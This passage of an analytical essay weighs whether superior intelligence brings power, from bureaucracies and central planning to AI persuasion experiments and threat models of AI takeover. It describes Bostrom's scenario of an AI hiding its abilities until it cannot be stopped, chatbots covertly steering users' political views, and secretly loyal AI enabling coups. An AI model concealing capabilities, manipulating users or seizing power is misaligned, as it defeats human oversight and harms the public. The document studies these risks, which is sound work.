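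Agnes Cornell and two other political scientists later tested the idea again, using data that go back to 1789 for some countries and accounting for lasting differences between countries. According to Lund University, they concluded that earlier comparisons had "vastly overstated" the relationship. Merit-based bureaucracy may still help growth, perhaps mainly in the short term and in recent decades, but they could not be sure it has any effect.

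### Skilled populations

The skills of the whole population may matter more than those of officials. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth*, combined results from international school tests in math and science from 1964 to 2003. Starting income and years of schooling explained a quarter of the differences in growth among 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Adding test scores raised the share to three quarters. A country whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points faster each year, which over 40 years would make it more than twice as rich as an otherwise similar country.

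Growth can also raise scores by paying for better schools, and many of the tests took place late in the period. Hanushek and Woessmann therefore compared scores from before 1985 with growth from 1980 to 2000. The link became stronger, although only 25 countries had early enough scores. Among immigrants to the United States, they found that people who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more, but people from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not. This suggests that the scores measure something schools teach and employers value. Hanushek and Woessmann still concede that nobody can establish cause and effect very convincingly from so few countries.

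Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) object that students take decades to become a large part of the workforce. When they compared the same test scores with later growth, from 1995 to 2014, the scores explained 11% of the differences in growth rather than 57%. Komatsu and Rappleye (2020), in *TINA comes to European Education*, add that the test scores of working-age adults explained at most 4%. But the later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, and the adult tests mostly cover rich countries, which differ less from one another. These results therefore don't rule out a large effect, but they make the estimate of two points a year look fragile.

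The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that cognitive skill matters much more for nations than for individuals. By his figures, a person with 30 more IQ points earns about 30% more, while a country whose average is 30 points higher is about eight times as rich. He attributes much of the difference to spillovers, the benefits that one person's skill brings to others. For example, skilled people save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. They also seem to cooperate more. Jones reviewed experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. If he is right, the moderate test scores of politicians are weak evidence of what intelligence is worth to their countries.

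Much of this evidence relies on very poor national IQ data compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Their 2002 book had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighboring countries. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed tests from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 80, where Lynn had reported less than 70. They criticized Lynn for choosing samples unsystematically and leaving out many with higher scores. In 2020, the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use the data.

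Better data would not show that the spillovers are real, because poverty can itself lower test scores through hunger, illness and lack of schooling. The comparison between countries also reflects other advantages of rich countries, such as ports and reliable courts. A worker who moves from Haiti to the United States can earn several times as much with the same skills. Surroundings clearly affect earnings a great deal, but the neighbors' test scores may account for only a small part of that effect.

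### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

A country full of skilled people still has to combine what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner cannot do this, because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. Statistics sent to a ministry would leave out the details that make such facts useful. Hierarchies also lose and distort information, but Hayek's argument would apply even if everyone reported honestly.

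Hayek thought prices solved much of the problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Other knowledge, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later called tacit, is hard to put in a report. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance.

The Soviet Union tested central planning on a huge scale from 1928, with officials in Moscow setting targets for factories and fixing most prices. Planning worked fairly well when leaders wanted large quantities of a few things. The country built heavy industry quickly, produced more tanks than Germany in the Second World War and launched the first satellite in 1957. Planning was much worse at matching millions of products to what people wanted. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories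 made the heaviest chandeliers they could, because planners measured their output in tons. By CIA estimates, economic growth slowed from nearly 6% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s.

This record fits Hayek's argument, but poor incentives could also explain it. The chandelier makers surely knew what customers wanted, but they had no reason to care. Managers also hid spare capacity, because a factory that beat its target usually got a higher one the next year, so even a planner with unlimited computing power would have had false figures.

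Some of Hayek's opponents expected computers to make central planning workable. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations of an economy in less than a second. In the Soviet Union, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network to collect and process economic data. Government departments fought over who would control it, and nobody built the full system.

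AI weakens part of Hayek's case. Businesses now record sales and deliveries as they happen, and machine learning can pick up patterns that experts cannot put into words, so some tacit knowledge is no longer confined to the people who have it. But some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people have to choose. Shoppers may not know what they would give up for a new product until they see it with a price. Factory managers would still have reasons to mislead the planner, and they could use AI to do it. A planner with today's AI would probably do far better than Soviet officials did, but it would have to compete with markets where every firm has AI too.

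### Governing from a simplified picture

States often deal with complicated societies by simplifying them, as the political scientist James Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A government that gives everyone a fixed surname and maps every field can tax and conscript people it could not previously find. These records make the state more powerful even though they leave out most of what local people know.

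Scott thinks the damage begins when officials change the world to match their picture of it. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees did very well, but the second grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. In the 1970s Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from their fields. Food production fell, partly because of the moves and partly because of drought.

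Scott argues that the worst disasters happen when a government is strong enough to impose its plan and the people are too weak to resist. Local resistance can correct a plan by forcing officials to deal with facts they left out. But Scott mostly chose failures, and the kinds of records used in those plans also help governments run vaccination campaigns. AI could reduce the need for simplification, since a forester who can track every tree has less reason to plant them in rows. It could also make surveillance cheaper and resistance harder, and governments would then lose one way to discover their mistakes.

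### Why rulers need other people

A ruler cannot personally collect taxes or guard a border. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always outnumber those who govern them, so even a tyrant depends on the opinions of his own soldiers. Weber used the word "legitimacy" for people's belief that a ruler has a right to their obedience. A ruler whom people consider legitimate needs far fewer officers to enforce obedience. Suppose one officer can supervise 20 people who would otherwise disobey. A country of 10 million would need 500,000 officers if nobody obeyed willingly, but only 25,000 if 95% did.

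In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defense minister and the heads of the police and the KGB, so they formally commanded most of the country's armed force and its best sources of information. But crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, some troops changed sides, an elite unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

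Dictators who can ignore the public still need the support of a smaller group. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them. A clever ruler may choose allies well and spot plots early. But allies have reason to fear a ruler who could govern without them, and they may try to remove the ruler before that happens.

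States can unite against a rising power for the same reason. Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that they usually ally against whichever state seems most threatening, based on its perceived intentions as well as its strength. Suppose one state has 40% of a region's military strength and three others have 20% each. It can beat any one of them alone, but together they outweigh it by 60 to 40. If growing a little stronger frightens the others into an alliance, the strong state may end up with less power than before. Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia in separate wars, then lost in 1813 and 1814 when they fought him together.

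Such alliances often fail to form, because each state would rather let the others do the fighting. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, helped by bribery and by diplomacy that kept them divided. William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward a balance of power. A state that was unusually good at hiding its ambitions or dividing its rivals could therefore gain a great deal.

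### Afghanistan and Iraq

In late 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. In 2003 an American-led force took Baghdad in three weeks. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military capacity.

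The United States and its allies spent almost 20 years building an Afghan state. In 2021 it had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, several times as many as the Taliban, although commanders had made up some of the names to collect their pay. The first provincial capital fell on August 6, and Kabul fell nine days later. Many garrisons negotiated their surrender. Some soldiers hadn't been paid for months, and after the United States decided to leave, few wanted to die for a government they considered corrupt. In parts of the countryside, people had long taken their disputes to Taliban courts, which were faster than the official ones and took fewer bribes.

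In Iraq, the occupation authorities dissolved the army and dismissed thousands of officials who belonged to the ruling party. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their jobs, and some joined the insurgency. In Japan after 1945, by contrast, the American occupiers kept the emperor and most of the civil service and governed through them. The project in Iraq did not fail completely, since the country got elected governments, but many of the governing parties were close to Iran, America's main rival in the region.

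Better judgment might have saved the Iraqi army, so intelligence matters in an occupation. American commanders later reduced the violence, partly by paying Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda. The commanders recognized the opportunity and used it well, but the tribes had to want the alliance. Many Sunnis then lost faith in the government in Baghdad. In 2014 perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took Mosul from an Iraqi force many times larger.

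### Whether better arguments can win consent

An organization that argued much better than its rivals might persuade people to support it. Weisiger doubts that even a perfect message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and expects suspicion of AI propaganda to strengthen nationalist resistance. Nobody has tested this in an occupied country, but several large experiments have measured how well AI persuades people about ordinary political questions.

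*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that combining the best methods would move opinions by 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first.

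Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. If compute stands in for intelligence, this implies a conversion elasticity of about 0.07 for a model that already moves opinions by 10 points. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) had also found sharply diminishing returns for single written messages.

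Training methods mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling models to use plenty of facts also helped, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the facts were often wrong. When researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

AI is also more persuasive than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people who had to persuade strangers by text.

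| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver quickly, and there is little sign that it found arguments no person could think of.

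Much of the persuasive effect wears off. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In the comparison with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared.

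Consent involves what people do as well as what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the methods that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, while they changed opinions mostly among those who did not. AI may therefore help get supporters to act even when it cannot win over their opponents.

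In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation changed other participants' opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that in a vote on such a payment, the open conversation would shift 21% of voters and the covert campaign about 1%, an effect that could be due to chance.

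Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the arguments, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it to a friend. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people per conversation but lose customers to a rival.

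A shift of one percentage point can decide a close election, so even a weak effect could give someone a lot of power. But the chatbots in these experiments had no opponent. In a real campaign the other side could use AI too, and much of the effect might cancel out. A government could avoid that problem by banning rival chatbots, but only if it already had enough loyal officials and police to enforce the ban.

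## Whether superior AI cognition would bring decisive strategic advantage

A government that banned its rivals' chatbots would need loyal officials and police to enforce the ban, unless AI systems and robots could do their jobs. AI may therefore escape some of the limits that have held back clever companies, armies and rulers. Some researchers expect it to escape nearly all of them. They argue that a superintelligence, or whoever controls one, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The argument needs four premises:

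1. AI systems come to out-think human organizations.
2. One system, or its owner, stays ahead of rival AI systems.
3. The leader turns its lead into technology, wealth, force or influence faster than others can respond.
4. The result is enough to overcome nuclear deterrence and an alliance of everyone else.

The premises are connected, because AI that does AI research would help make the first one true and could also widen the leader's lead. But each can fail separately. For example, a company might have by far the best AI in the world and still be unable to counter a submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

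### The case for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine could have: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. An AI that was good enough at the first could use it to acquire the other five. In his takeover scenario, an AI becomes better than its developers at designing AI and rapidly improves itself. It hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

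Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how fast AI improves compared with the gap between competing projects, which is usually months or years. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably complete that change before any other project began it, but rivals would have time to catch up if the change took decades.

The speed of the change depends on what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). This is how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Suppose one unit of improvement lets an AI find k further units, which let it find k² more, and so on. The total improvement is:

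1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, and if k is 0.9, it never exceeds 10. But if k is 1.1, each step is larger than the last, so the total reaches 64 after 20 steps and keeps growing without limit. People who disagree slightly about k can therefore make very different forecasts. And k would fall if the easy improvements ran out.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into stages. Better AI does more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled shows that the first stage is strong. He also thinks it counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, since a shortage of compute did not prevent the speed-up. This second inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right that researchers also got more compute for experiments.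 Davidson concludes that it is still uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating, but that fully automating AI research would make it two to three times faster even if it did not.

Others are more confident. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human researchers without AI.

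Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A beginner who plays a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win, and they think people would be in the same position against a superintelligence. Their argument therefore does not depend on any particular takeover plan.

Their online supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, makes this more precise with the idea of relative efficiency. Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some field if Bob cannot predict any way she is failing to pursue her goals well. She need not be perfect. Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most chess players, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. If a superintelligence were efficient relative to people at everything, it would already have avoided any flaw they could see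 in its plan.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to defeat a superintelligence with an obvious trick, but it mostly ignores what each side starts with. If Carlsen started without his queen and both rooks, he would lose to a strong club player, even one who could not improve on any of Carlsen's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that an AI would start with enough resources or could get them. They think it could get them, for example by making money online and paying people to act for it.

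### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress toward the first premise is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours.

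A 27-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can replace an employee for 27 hours, because most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project and would work faster.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

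Models do worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies also seems harder for models than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations start from a general index of AI ability, so the gap does not mean that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

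The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a person 11.5 hours. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

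Some of July's gain came from better organization. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The leading model, Fable 5, also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. But AI systems were poor at grading the finished projects, and scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as highly as people did. This would be a serious weakness in an organization that has to rely on AI to check the work of other AI.

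Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the top models met about two thirds of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI systems can already beat skilled people at many programming tasks, but they do not yet out-think whole organizations. That could change soon, given how fast the scores are rising.

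### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that talk of superintelligence confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change its environment. An extremely capable AI system could still have little power if people did not give it money, machines or authority. They envision a future in which people and organizations stay in control and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

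Narayanan and Kapoor think people became powerful more through their tools than through their biology. They see AI as another such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing. They do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because it would not remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI.

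The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it shows only that capability does not automatically become power. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that treating people and their AI as one unit credits the people with every improvement in the AI. By around 2013, a person no longer added anything to a chess computer, though Garry Kasparov had argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. If the same happened in business, firms that kept a person in every decision would lose to firms that did not.

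Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most work is unlike chess, where enormous amounts of fast calculation are decisive. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply overstates the evidence in claiming that it is already falsifying both predictions. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. They are more persuasive than expert debaters, but the experiments mostly measured opinions and petition signatures, not whether people would act against their own interests.

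The reply is stronger on whether people will keep AI away from power, because external limits protect people only as long as someone maintains them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI because it would make too many errors. But a company in a race may accept some errors to move faster, and the Pentagon has already asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes".

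### War and nuclear weapons

Weisiger expects advanced AI to bring real military advantages, but smaller ones than many people imagine. One reason is that capable enemies avoid being predictable. In 1940, Germany defeated France by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superintelligence might identify the best gamble, but Weisiger points out that it could still fail.

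On the battlefield, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AI might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still suffer some. AI's ability to act faster than people would help, for example in controlling swarms of drones. But any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other side's main target, so the side using it would have to keep replacing what it lost. Armies can gain much of this speed without human-level AI, and defenders can use AI too. Weisiger expects the largest gains against armies unprepared for modern war.

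He thinks AI could outperform people most clearly in hacking. But countries can keep critical systems disconnected from the internet, and an AI has no reliable way around that, though it might sometimes succeed. Around 2009 the Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive.

Weisiger considers nuclear weapons the most obvious obstacle. A leader who tried to destroy an enemy's arsenal would have to be almost certain of destroying all of it. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise it to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher.

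An attack that disabled the enemy's command system would change this calculation, because one success might stop every launch. Nuclear states prepare for this possibility. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells their commanders what to do if the government is destroyed.

Technology could also make arsenals easier to find. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces more vulnerable. Weisiger's argument assumes that these weapons are easier to hide than to find, and a superintelligence might change that. But nobody has shown how it would, and a leader could not fully test the method without starting a nuclear war.

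Even a nuclear monopoly might not bring dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Bostrom thinks human leaders hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Leaders may not want to rule the world, may dislike large risks, and may fear that other insiders will take any power gained. This weakens the comparison for an AI that acts for itself, but much less for a government that uses AI, because people would still make the decision.

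Nuclear deterrence is most convincing against a sudden attack on something a country considers vital. It would do much less to stop a rival from becoming richer every year.

### Winning by ordinary competition

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to gain power in this less dramatic way. He thinks games such as *Diplomacy* make people overrate clever scheming, and that power in real life comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government that gives him authority. Training an AI to write excellent code does not give it similar authority.

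Patel thinks intelligence matters more for whole societies than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outwit the world.

*AI is not normal technology* responds that powerful people don't need to be brilliant because they can hire physicists. AI systems could likewise hire people and other AI systems. One of Patel's readers adds that thousands of nearly identical AI copies could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill and work toward the same goals. These replies show how AI might gain cooperation, but neither explains why people would keep trusting an AI that was plainly working against them.

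Patel's alternative could lead to much the same outcome. If automated firms beat all others, their owners could end up with most of the world's wealth without announcing a takeover, and so could the AI systems if the owners lost control of them. *Three notions of power* suggests that advanced AI would have little use for dominance hierarchies and would rely more on bargaining power, which mostly means money.

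### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Davidson, 2025) argues that a country leading in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output by growing faster, without having to outwit other countries. Today, growth depends partly on the number of workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, a country could build more workers in its factories, and those workers could build more factories.

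If two economies follow the same path and one is L months ahead, with output doubling every D months, then:

Leader's output / follower's output = 2^(L/D)

A lead of fixed length becomes far more valuable as growth speeds up. The table shows what a six-month lead is worth.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
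| 23 years (about 3% growth a year) | 1.02 times | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 59% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% |

A six-month lead hardly matters at ordinary growth rates. If output doubled every month, the same lead would give the leader 64 times the follower's output, even if both made equally good decisions at each stage of growth.

Nobody knows whether an economy could double in a month. Factories take time to build, and many economists expect bottlenecks to keep growth far slower. A follower might shorten its lag by copying the leader. It might also control something the leader needs. Only the Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and such a supplier can demand a large share of the gains from trade. Countries that saw themselves falling behind might also attack or sabotage the leader while they still could.

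*Intelligence as privilege escalation* argues that power usually grows in proportion to the power someone already has, though a large enough gap in intelligence might allow sudden jumps. If growth is proportional, the countries with the most chips and energy would be most likely to outgrow the rest.

A much larger economy does not guarantee control, either. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. A country whose economy had outgrown all others might eventually afford an effective missile defense. Until then, its rivals could remain independent even as they became much less important.

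### How AI organizations would differ from human ones

Studies of companies and armies cannot fully settle the question, because AI organizations could do things that no human organization can. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), Patel argues that people overlook the collective advantages of AI. A company could run thousands of copies of its best AI engineer, which is impossible with a human engineer. It could also update all the copies on the same day, whereas the Indian textile firms took years to spread better practices from one plant to another.

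METR finds that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At ten times human speed, a year of thinking would take about five weeks, but experiments and customers would not speed up to match.

The supply of AI staff would be huge but not unlimited, because every copy needs compute. If two rivals had equally good models but one had twice as many chips, that rival could run about twice as many copies.

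Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Averaging their estimates is as good as averaging those of this many independent advisers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between the copies' errors, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and adding a million more would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two. This limit matters for judgments such as whether an enemy is bluffing, but less for work that copies can divide among themselves, such as checking a million lines of code.

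If all its copies shared a memory, an AI organization could also avoid many of the losses in a human hierarchy, but we cannot learn from human organizations how much it would gain.

The obedience of AI systems may matter more than any of this. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace those people and let a small group seize power. They also warn that someone could secretly train a government's AI systems to be loyal to that person. The need for consent would then protect people much less from those who control their country's AI. Such a coup would not disarm other countries, but it could give a few people control of a state that already has an army and nuclear weapons.

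### The step from apes to humans

Human dominance over other apes is the most dramatic example of intelligence becoming power. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to better brains did not fall off sharply during human evolution, because natural selection kept favoring large brains even though they use a lot of energy.

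The power people gained from larger brains is hard to quantify. If a brain three times as large gave people a million times as much power, the conversion elasticity would be more than 12, far higher than anything in the evidence about firms or armies. But brain size is probably the wrong measure, because people may have crossed a threshold when they became able to use language and build on what earlier generations had learned. Nobody knows whether there is another such threshold above human intelligence.

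The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that accumulated culture explains much of human success. Because they lacked local knowledge of food, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion in 1861 in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. Henrich's argument supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people owe their power to more than their biology. But a chimpanzee raised among people still cannot learn to design a rifle, so a capable brain is necessary too. An AI system would also start with most of what people have written down, so it would not need thousands of years to accumulate that knowledge.

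Chimpanzees also cannot copy human technology or hire human advisers, whereas states and companies can copy and buy AI. The comparison is therefore most worrying if one AI system gets so far ahead that neither people nor their own AI systems can understand its methods. Rivals whose AI is only a few months behind are much more like competing firms than like apes.

### What a six-month lead could be worth

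The formula for economic growth also works for time horizons. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that is six months ahead has a horizon 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as its rival's. If we assume, for illustration, that the horizon measures intelligence, the ratio of their power is 3.2 raised to the conversion elasticity. The table also covers a case in which AI research speeds up until horizons double every month, and gives the lead a developer would need at the present pace to have 100 times its rival's power.

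| Conversion elasticity | Power ratio from a six-month lead, doubling every 3.6 months | Power ratio from a six-month lead, doubling every month | Lead needed for 100 times the power, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 64 | 2 years |
| 2 | 10 | 4,096 | 1 year |

At an elasticity of 0.2, the leader gains only a modest advantage even if progress becomes much faster. At an elasticity of 1, the leader gains a large but probably not decisive advantage at the present pace of progress, and might gain a decisive one with a doubling time of one month.

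Nobody has measured the elasticity for an AI developer or a state. In narrower settings, it ranged from about 0.07 for models that persuade people to 2 for the fund managers in Berk and Green's model, though the figures use different measures of intelligence. The elasticity may also change as AI improves, falling where more intelligence adds little or rising sharply if AI finds a new kind of technology.

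Time horizons don't measure intelligence either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The choice of scale can greatly change the estimated advantage. If intelligence rose only with the square root of the horizon, the six-month lead would make the leader 1.8 times as intelligent as its rival instead of 3.2 times, and an elasticity of 1 would give it only 1.8 times the power.
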